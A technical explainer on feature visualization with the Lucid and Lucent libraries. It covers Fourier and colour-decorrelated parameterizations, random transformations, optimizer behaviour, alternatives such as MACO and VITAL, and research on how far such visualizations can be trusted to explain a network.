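For the same $g$, the lowest frequencies move 64² = 4,096 times as far as those at $f = 0.5$. Adam, Lucid's usual optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This cancels the $s$ in the gradient, so $z$ moves by about $\eta$ and $c$ by about $\eta s$, which reduces the ratio to 64.

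With raw pixels, Adam tends to make the noise worse because it moves every pixel by a similar amount, even if the pixel's gradient is tiny. This resembles steepest ascent under the $L^\infty$ norm, which measures a change by the largest change to any single pixel. Olah and colleagues show that the steepest ascent direction under this norm contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient.

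### The colour matrix

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colours. In photographs, red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together because brightness varies more than hue does. The port stores a 3-by-3 matrix $M$. Its columns $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ hold the amounts of red, green and blue, from top to bottom, that each of the three inputs adds:

$$m_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 \\ 0.27 \\ 0.27 \end{pmatrix}, \quad m_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 \\ 0 \\ -0.09 \end{pmatrix}, \quad m_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 \\ -0.05 \\ 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

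The source code of visual, another library with a Fourier parameterization, has a matrix with the same first row. Before using $M$, the port divides it by the length of its longest column, $\sqrt{0.26^2 + 0.27^2 + 0.27^2} \approx 0.462$, which changes only the overall scale.

The input (1, 0, 0) then gives (0.563, 0.584, 0.584). After the sigmoid, this changes a mid-grey pixel at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to a lighter grey, about (0.64, 0.64, 0.64). The input (0, 1, 0) gives (0.195, 0, -0.195), which raises red and lowers blue, so the same pixel becomes a slightly orange grey at (0.55, 0.50, 0.45). The input (0, 0, 1) does something similar with green and magenta. Equal steps in the optimizer's coordinates change brightness about 3.6 times as much as the red-blue contrast and 7.5 times as much as the green-magenta one. The matrix therefore scales colour directions much as $s(f)$ scales frequencies.

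The option `decorrelate=True` turns this on. The name is confusing because the matrix multiplication adds correlations to the image, while "decorrelate" refers to the coordinates the optimizer works in. In Lucent, the option is on by default in `image` but off in the lower-level function `to_valid_rgb`, so anyone who assembles a parameterization by hand has to set it.

There is also a mismatch between the article and the code. *Feature Visualization* describes measuring the colour correlations in the training set and applying a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the covariance matrix $C$ as $LL^\top$ with $L$ triangular. But $M$ is not triangular, and its name in the code, `color_correlation_svd_sqrt`, refers to a singular value decomposition (SVD). For a covariance matrix this has the form $C = USU^\top$, and $M = US^{1/2}$ is a square root of $C$ in the same sense as $L$:

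$$MM^\top = US^{1/2}S^{1/2}U^\top = C = LL^\top$$

If the components of $z$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance of $Mz$ is $MM^\top$ and that of $Lz$ is $LL^\top$. Both equal $C$, so either matrix restores the colour correlations. Multiplying the stored matrix by its transpose gives a covariance matrix with correlations of about 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue.

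Plain gradient steps would produce the same updates with either root, because the colour step is always $\eta MM^\top g = \eta Cg$. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes matters with Adam. The SVD root has the more natural axes, since one of them is almost pure brightness.

### Does preconditioning only save time?

Lucid's tutorial optimizes channel 2 of `mixed4a` for 512 steps with each parameterization. The channel scores 808.8 with pixels and 1191.0 with Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colour, 47% more. Three recorded runs of channel 476 with the default parameterization scored between 1150.8 and 1281.2, a spread of about 11%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the tutorial changes the spatial and colour coordinates together, so the scores don't show how much each contributes. They also don't show whether the pixel version would have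 caught up after more steps.

That last question is hard to settle. Changing coordinates in this way is called preconditioning. If $x = Az$ is the image before the sigmoid, a gradient step on $z$ has the effect

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, AA^\top \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The Fourier parameterization can describe every image that pixels can, so the objective has the same maxima in both. However, the optimization follows a different path, which can lead to a different local maximum when there are many. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualization to image generators, stresses that dividing the gradient's spectrum by frequency doesn't move the local maxima. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) stresses the compatible point that the optimization may reach a different maximum.

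Olah and colleagues have some evidence that the preconditioner only speeds up optimization and some that it also acts as a regularizer. Gradient ascent keeps improving the score as they increase the number of steps exponentially, so an ordinary run has not converged, and the preconditioner may just help it make more progress in the same number of steps. But with all other regularization switched off, the preconditioner still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns.

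The distinction matters less in practice because Lucid runs usually stop before convergence. At Adam's usual learning rate of 0.05, a coefficient can move by about 25.6 in 512 steps. For one of the lowest frequencies, that changes the values before the colour matrix by up to 12.8, more than enough to reach black or white. For a wave near $f = 0.5$, the change is at most about 0.2. The step count therefore limits noise, but only weakly, because thousands of high-frequency waves can add up.

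A recent experiment outside Lucid suggests that the optimization path does affect the result. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) also used a Fourier spectrum, decorrelated colours and a sigmoid. They looked for images that would activate the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, in a model that predicts brain activity from video. When they started the optimization at the full 256 by 256 resolution, the area's activation was 3.59 times the average of the other regions they compared. When they started at 64 by 64 and worked up, the ratio was 13.33. They think the early low-resolution steps fix the image's global structure before fine texture becomes available.

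Colour gave the optimizer more ways to add noise. At 64 by 64, colour and greyscale images scored almost the same (0.343 and 0.339), but the colour images had a fine pink and teal texture over the face. Preconditioning did not remove the noise here, so Bladon and Bent chose greyscale for their main results. These comparisons used one brain region and a large video transformer, and may not apply to a channel of InceptionV1.

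### Shared tensors and CPPNs

Lucid accepts any differentiable function that returns an image, so users can replace the Fourier parameterization. Some alternatives change the coordinates and also make many images impossible to represent.

The function `lowres_tensor` stores a small grid of numbers and enlarges it by interpolation. An 8-by-8 grid enlarged to 128 by 128 can't contain fine noise or fine detail. In one recorded test with six images that shift from channel 476 to channel 460 of `mixed4a`, a shared 8-by-8 grid scored 363.3 and a shared 128-by-128 grid scored 6464.3.

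The low-resolution grids are more useful in combination. Six separately optimized images put their eyes and swirls in different places, which makes them hard to compare. To line them up, one can give each image its own Fourier coefficients and add several coarse grids that all six share:

```python
def aligned_images():
    shape = (6, 128, 128, 3)
    image = spatial.fft_image(shape)
    for n in [64, 32, 16, 8]:
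        image += lowres.lowres_tensor(shape, (1, n, n, 3))
    return color.to_valid_rgb(image, decorrelate=True)
```

The gradient of a shared grid is the sum of the gradients from all six images, so a coarse layout that suits all of them develops quickly. Each image's separate coefficients add the differences between images. The grid can also be interpolated along the batch dimension. If its first dimension is 2 instead of 1, the layout changes smoothly from the first image to the last.

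The image can also be represented by a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour. The optimizer then changes the network's weights. Lucent's default has eight hidden layers of 24 channels, as in Lucid's own example. This gives it 8,451 weights, compared with 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Since the CPPN is a smooth function of position, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and Lucid's example uses no random transformations. One can also optimize at 224 pixels and then evaluate the same CPPN on a finer grid to get a sharp 800-pixel image. The drawback is that the images have a recognizable style of flowing curves, and it is difficult to tell how much of that style comes from the network under study.

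Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, take an approach close to Lucid's low-resolution grids. They add up components of every size from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

This sum of components at different resolutions uses about 11.3 million numbers to describe an image of 150,528 values. It can still represent any image, because the largest component could do so alone. It acts as a preconditioner, since a broad shape can grow in nearly all the components at once but a pixel-sized pattern can grow only in the largest ones. Using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space, Fort and Whitaker generated recognizable scenes whose power falls as $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs. Optimizing raw pixels produced noise, and combining random shifts, pixel noise and several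 CLIP models produced only partial structure.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used this parameterization on Gemma 3, a model that takes both text and images as input. They optimized an image to match the model's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter". They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimization, to identify what the image showed, given its category. GPT-5 recognized about half of the animals even at the first layer. Without the category, it recognized only animals reliably.

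### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) make the most direct criticism of Lucid's parameterization in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used it to visualize all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and lets the patches exchange information. On average, the resulting images had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that boosting low frequencies is no longer enough when a network is very deep.

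Their method, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as $z = re^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of the wave and the phase $\varphi$ sets where its peaks lie. MACO fixes $r$ at its average over a set of photographs and optimizes only $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\tau$ is a random transformation that adds noise to the image, then crops and resizes it. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because experiments on human vision show that people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognize objects. Unlike Lucid's scaling, fixing the magnitude is a hard constraint, so high frequencies can't build up however long the optimization runs.

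A comparison of MACO with Lucid's method used 500 class images per method on three networks. For each network, six other classifiers were tested on the images. In all 18 cases, they identified the class more accurately from MACO's images than from those made with Lucid's method, by 11 to 70 percentage points. FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), improved much less. On ResNetV2, it was 318.15 for Lucid's method and 312.66 for MACO.

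In an ablation on one of the transformers, complete MACO had an FID of 211.0, against 259.0 for the Fourier method. Without the crops, the noise and a transparency mask that hides unimportant areas, MACO's FID rose to 324.5, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 312.5 without its own transformations. Much of MACO's advantage on this measure therefore depends on its transformations, and the fixed magnitudes alone don't provide it.

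Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict what activates a class. They analysed data from 174 participants, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which copy would activate a given class more. Compared with Lucid's method, MACO raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5 with its mask and 1.9 without it. Lucid's pictures gave no significant improvement over no pictures. This is a serious concern for anyone using Lucid's default on class outputs, but the study didn't cover InceptionV1 or the hidden channels that Lucid users mostly look at.

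A drawback of the constraint is that every MACO image contains the average amount of every frequency, even if a plain background would activate the target more. If a channel responds to a fine grating, most of the energy in its ideal image is at one frequency, and MACO can't show that frequency alone. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

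### Work since MACO

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a prediction, as one step in describing them in words. But MACO's lead over Lucid's Fourier parameterization is less consistent in later tests. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared the methods on five networks, and the Fourier method had the better FID on three. DenseNet121 classified 15.5% of its Fourier images as the intended class, but only 9.2% of its MACO images.

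VITAL, their own method, no longer maximizes an activation. It takes real photographs as references and adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of the photographs. Görgün and colleagues then asked CLIP to name the class of each image. The table gives the percentage it got right, with ordinary photographs for comparison:

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
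|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

In a study, 58 participants also found VITAL's images easier to understand. However, part of this advantage comes from the reference photographs. If the photographs all show a bird on grass, matching their activations can put grass in the image even when the neuron responds only to the beak, which is the problem optimization was meant to avoid. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for hidden neurons by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. CLIP's score can't be used to check whether the weighting has worked, because it measures how recognizable the class is, not which visible features the network uses.

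## Random transformations, the optimization run and checking the result

Fourier coefficients slow the growth of high-frequency noise but don't rule it out. Lucid's second defence is to shift, resize and rotate the image at random before every optimization step. If $\tau$ is one of these random transformations, the optimizer tries to raise the average activation over all of them:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a(\tau(x))\right]$$

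A pattern that activates the channel only at one exact alignment adds little to this average. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) reports that even small transformations seem very effective on images, especially when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies directly.

### The four operations

- `pad(w)` adds a border of `w` pixels on every side.
- `jitter(d)` shifts the image. In visual, which reimplements parts of Lucid in PyTorch, it cuts out a window `d` pixels narrower and lower than the image, at a random position. A jitter of 8 therefore has 9 possible positions in each dimension, or 81 in all.
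- `random_scale` picks a factor from a list and resizes the image.
- `random_rotate` picks an angle from a list and turns the image about its centre.

Lucid applies a stack of random transformations in order, starting with padding so that jitter has a border to crop. The default values below come from Lucent's copy of the stack. The last column shows the strongest stack in Lucid's tutorial.

| | Default | 2017 article | Tutorial |
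|---|---|---|---|
| Padding per side | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| First jitter | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Scale | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| Rotation | up to 10° | up to 5° | up to 10° |
| Second jitter | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Final crop of the padding | no | yes | no |

The default stack resizes and rotates the image twice as far as the article's stack but shifts it half as far. Its padding of 12 equals the sum of its two jitters, so shifts alone never crop the picture. Six of the 26 entries in its list of angles are zero, so the image stays unrotated in about 23% of steps. The tutorial's list favours small angles more heavily, with about 69% of its entries between -2° and 1°.

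### Why the noise depends on alignment

In the earlier example of a filter that moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel gets a double share of the gradient. If the image shifts by one pixel, the neighbours get the double share instead. A jitter of 2 shifts the image by 0, 1 or 2 pixels, so half of the pixels get the double share in two thirds of the steps and the other half in one third. This reduces the average imbalance to a third, and a jitter of 8 reduces it to a ninth.

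Deeper layers need larger shifts. InceptionV1 halves the resolution four times before `mixed4a`, so the alignment between the image and that layer's grid repeats only every 16 pixels. The article's first jitter covers all 16 alignments, while the two default jitters together cover shifts of 0 to 12 pixels. Rotation and scaling add further shifts everywhere except at the centre. For example, one degree of rotation moves a point by about 1.1 pixels if it is 64 pixels from the centre.

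Resizing and rotating also blur the finest patterns. The new pixels fall between the old ones, and their values are weighted averages of the nearest old pixels. The average halfway between a black pixel and a white one is grey, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel can vanish before it reaches the network. A larger shape, such as an eye, changes little.

The transformation has to change at every step. With one fixed shift, the optimizer would produce noise aligned to the shifted grid. In TensorFlow 1, the random operations are part of the computation graph, so each run of the session draws new values. Ports can accidentally stop drawing new values at each step. In the port visual, for example, passing a seed to a transformation resets the random generator at every call, so every step gets the same shift.

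Transformations can also suppress real features. A channel that responds only to lines at a precise angle activates less when the image rotates by up to 10°, and the resulting picture may be a compromise between angles. `random_rotate` is worth removing for any channel that seems to depend on orientation.

### What the scores measure

Lucid's tutorial visualizes channel 476 of `mixed4a` with three transformation settings. After 512 steps, the channel scores 2420.1 without transformations, 1853.5 (23% lower) with a jitter of two pixels, and 1196.0 (51% lower) with the strong stack.

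Optimizing without random transformations produces the highest score but the noisiest image, because the optimizer can use any pattern that raises the activation, including noise that works at only one alignment. With transformations, the image has to do well on average over many alignments. This is a harder task, so the score falls, but the image may well be easier to interpret.

Padding also lowers the score, because the channel objective averages over the whole frame, including the border. With the strong stack, a picture 128 pixels wide sits in a frame about 150 pixels wide, so roughly 27% of the frame is border. With the default stack, about 16% is border. The jitter of 2 has no padding, so its 23% drop must have another cause, probably alignment.

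The printed number also comes from a single random draw, because Lucid evaluates the objective on the image as transformed at that step. The default stack scored 1150.8 on this channel, 4% less than the strong stack, and chance could explain a difference that small. A fairer comparison would apply the same few hundred transformations to each finished image and average the activations. Even this average would measure only how robustly the image activates the channel, not how well a person can interpret it.

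### Inside `render_vis`

Most of the work happens in `make_vis_T`, which `render_vis` calls first. It builds the graph in this order:

1. Create the image tensor from the parameterization.
2. Combine the transformations into one function and apply it to the image.
3. Import the network, with the transformed image as its input.
4. Evaluate the objective on the network's activations.
5. Add an operation called `vis_op`, which performs one optimizer step.

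After that, `render_vis` only has to run `vis_op` repeatedly and save the image at chosen steps. A Lucid notebook on semi-transparent visualizations does the same by hand, and for a single channel its loop reduces to this:

```python
with tf.Graph().as_default(), tf.Session():
    image = param.image(128)
    obj = objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476)
    T = render.make_vis_T(model, obj, image)
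    tf.global_variables_initializer().run()
    for step in range(512):
        T("vis_op").run()
    picture = image.eval()
```

The notebook needs its own loop because it optimizes a picture and the background behind it in opposite directions. Its developers suspected that a background optimized against the channel would show more precisely which parts of the picture matter, but it worked no better than random noise. Such a loop is also useful for recording the parts of a combined objective separately.

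The saved picture is the image before transformation, so the network has probably never received it in exactly that form. Penalties such as total variation also apply to the untransformed image, since they are computed from `T("input")`.

In Lucid, the network accepts an image of any size, so a default picture reaches it at about 140 pixels. Lucent's rendering code, which *Note on Feature Visualization* reproduces, first enlarges the input to 224 pixels if the picture is smaller than that. A pattern of a given size on the network's input is therefore about 1.6 times smaller in Lucent's saved picture than in Lucid's, so Lucent's picture of the same channel may show more copies of it.

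### Adam and the number of steps

Lucid's notebooks use Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, as the 2017 article did, and Lucent has the same default. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient $g$ and its square. With TensorFlow's standard settings, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, each number $z$ in the parameterization changes as follows:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad z \leftarrow z + 0.05\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

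This works well with random transformations. If the gradient has the same sign and size at every step, $z$ moves by the full 25.6 in 512 steps. If the size stays the same but the sign flips at random from one transformation to the next, the steps mostly cancel, and $z$ typically moves by only $0.05\sqrt{512} \approx 1.1$. Patterns that improve the objective under every transformation therefore grow about 23 times as much as the others.

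The pictures in the 2017 article took 2,560 steps, five times Lucid's default of 512. By the same calculation the factor would rise to about 51, though noise with a small but consistent advantage would also have more time to grow. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, point out that there is no principled way to choose when to stop. They chose by eye for some of their illustrations, in two cases stopping after only 6 steps, because longer runs gave oversaturated colours.

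The `thresholds` argument lists the steps at which `render_vis` saves an image, so users can compare several stopping points. The largest value sets the length of the run. The Lucid notebook on high-frequency noise saves images after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. Adding 2,560 to the list allows a fairer comparison with the article's appendix, since a 512-step picture may look less developed only because the run was shorter.

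### When the image stays grey

If a channel starts out negative everywhere, its gradient after the ReLU is zero, so the optimization may never start. Using a `_pre_relu` layer as the objective avoids this, but not every network has a layer with such a name.

Lucid therefore changes the ReLU's gradient at the start of a run. The details here come from visual's port. Let $u$ be the input of a ReLU and $g$ the derivative of the objective with respect to its output. The ordinary rule passes $g$ back where $u$ is positive and zero where $u$ is negative. The changed rule also passes $g$ back where $u$ is negative and $g$ is positive, so the optimizer can push negative units up towards zero but not further down.

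If $u = -3$ and $g = 1$, the true derivative is zero, but the changed rule gives 1. The optimizer therefore keeps raising $u$ until it crosses zero and the ordinary gradient applies. In the port, the changed rule applies only during the first 16 steps, and only to an image whose ordinary gradient is zero throughout the layer, so it has no effect on a run that starts normally.

Optimization can stall at the start and leave a plain grey image. In an example from Lucent's documentation, this happens with channel 476 of torchvision's `inception4a` when the list of transformations is empty, and increasing the standard deviation of the random starting image solves the problem. According to the documentation, grey images appear when the optimizer can't find a better image nearby, which happens more often without transformations. A grey result therefore doesn't show what the channel responds to,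 and the first thing to try is a noisier starting image.

### Does a network process these pictures like photographs?

A clear picture can still mislead readers about how the network handles real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, using the units of its last layer because each represents a known class. They made the pictures with Lucent at its default 512 steps.

If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer they computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations of two images, in three kinds of pairs: photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and a visualization with a photograph of its class. They then rescaled the result:

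$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

The value of $s$ is 1 when the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of some other class do. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers, $s$ was close to 0. It rose only in the last third, where some rise was expected because the optimization targets the last layer.

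Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would fail this test by computing the two baselines again with other photographs, including some from NINCO, a dataset that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same NINCO class still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unfamiliarity isn't the cause of the failure or the visualizations are far more unfamiliar than the NINCO photographs.

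The result is strong evidence against the view that class visualizations show how the network normally processes images, but it has limits. The correlation compares activations position by position, so part of the gap could come from layout. Photographs of one class often have the subject in the middle and a typical background, while a visualization may repeat a beak all over the frame. The experiment also covered only ten classes of one network and didn't test hidden channels, which most Lucid users look at. A channel in `mixed4a` has far fewer layers below it in which the processing could diverge than a class output does.

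A picture can also pass the test and still mislead. For example, the visualization of a unit that responds to grass might show a realistic cow on grass. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Visualizations are therefore unsuitable for auditing a network that someone else trained.

### What a maximum leaves open

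Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether feature visualization, if it worked perfectly, would guarantee that one can predict a unit's activation for another image. Working perfectly here means finding the exact images $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ at which the unit $f$ has its lowest and highest activation.

Guessing that a unit's output is midway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is wrong by at most half the range. They prove that for neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualization can guarantee anything better. Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 show why. The first stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays there. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so they have the same "visualization". At 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so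 any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

One also cannot reliably tell whether a new activation will be closer to the minimum or the maximum. Guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight line with one input. If the output can change only slowly with the input, one can answer the easier question of which end the activation is closer to.

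This is a worst-case theorem, and nobody knows how often trained networks behave like the counterexamples. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants used visualizations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. However, the two photographs were extreme cases, and strongly activating photographs helped participants more than visualizations did. The theorem also applies to explanations made up of the most activating photographs, so it gives no reason to prefer them to visualizations.

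Simpler units may be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues measured the simplicity of 84 InceptionV1 units by starting from strongly activating photographs and recording how sharply the gradient turned between the first optimization steps. People tended to interpret units with smaller turns better (a correlation of -0.36). A second measure of simplicity showed no such relationship, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

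### Checking a picture

The easiest check is to rerun the optimization from several random starts, with `use_fixed_seed` off because that option makes runs repeatable. A detail that appears in only one of five runs is probably an accident of that run, but even a detail that appears in all five may be an artefact of the settings.

If a shape disappears when the transformations change slightly, it's poor evidence about the channel. The Lucid notebook on noise includes a gentle set of transformations, with a jitter of 1, scaling of up to about 10% and rotation of up to 5°, to compare with the default set. A diverse batch of images can show whether the channel also responds to something else.

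None of this replaces looking at photographs, both the few that activate the channel most and some that activate it moderately or hardly at all, since the optimized image shows only the extreme. It also helps to compare activation values, because Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than any natural image does. An image that activates the channel several times more strongly than the top photograph shows how the channel behaves in a range it may never reach in normal use.

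Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. In practice, that means writing down what the picture seems to show, collecting new photographs with that feature and similar ones without it, and measuring the channel's activation on both. If the photographs without the feature activate the channel just as strongly, the description is wrong, even if the picture looks clear.
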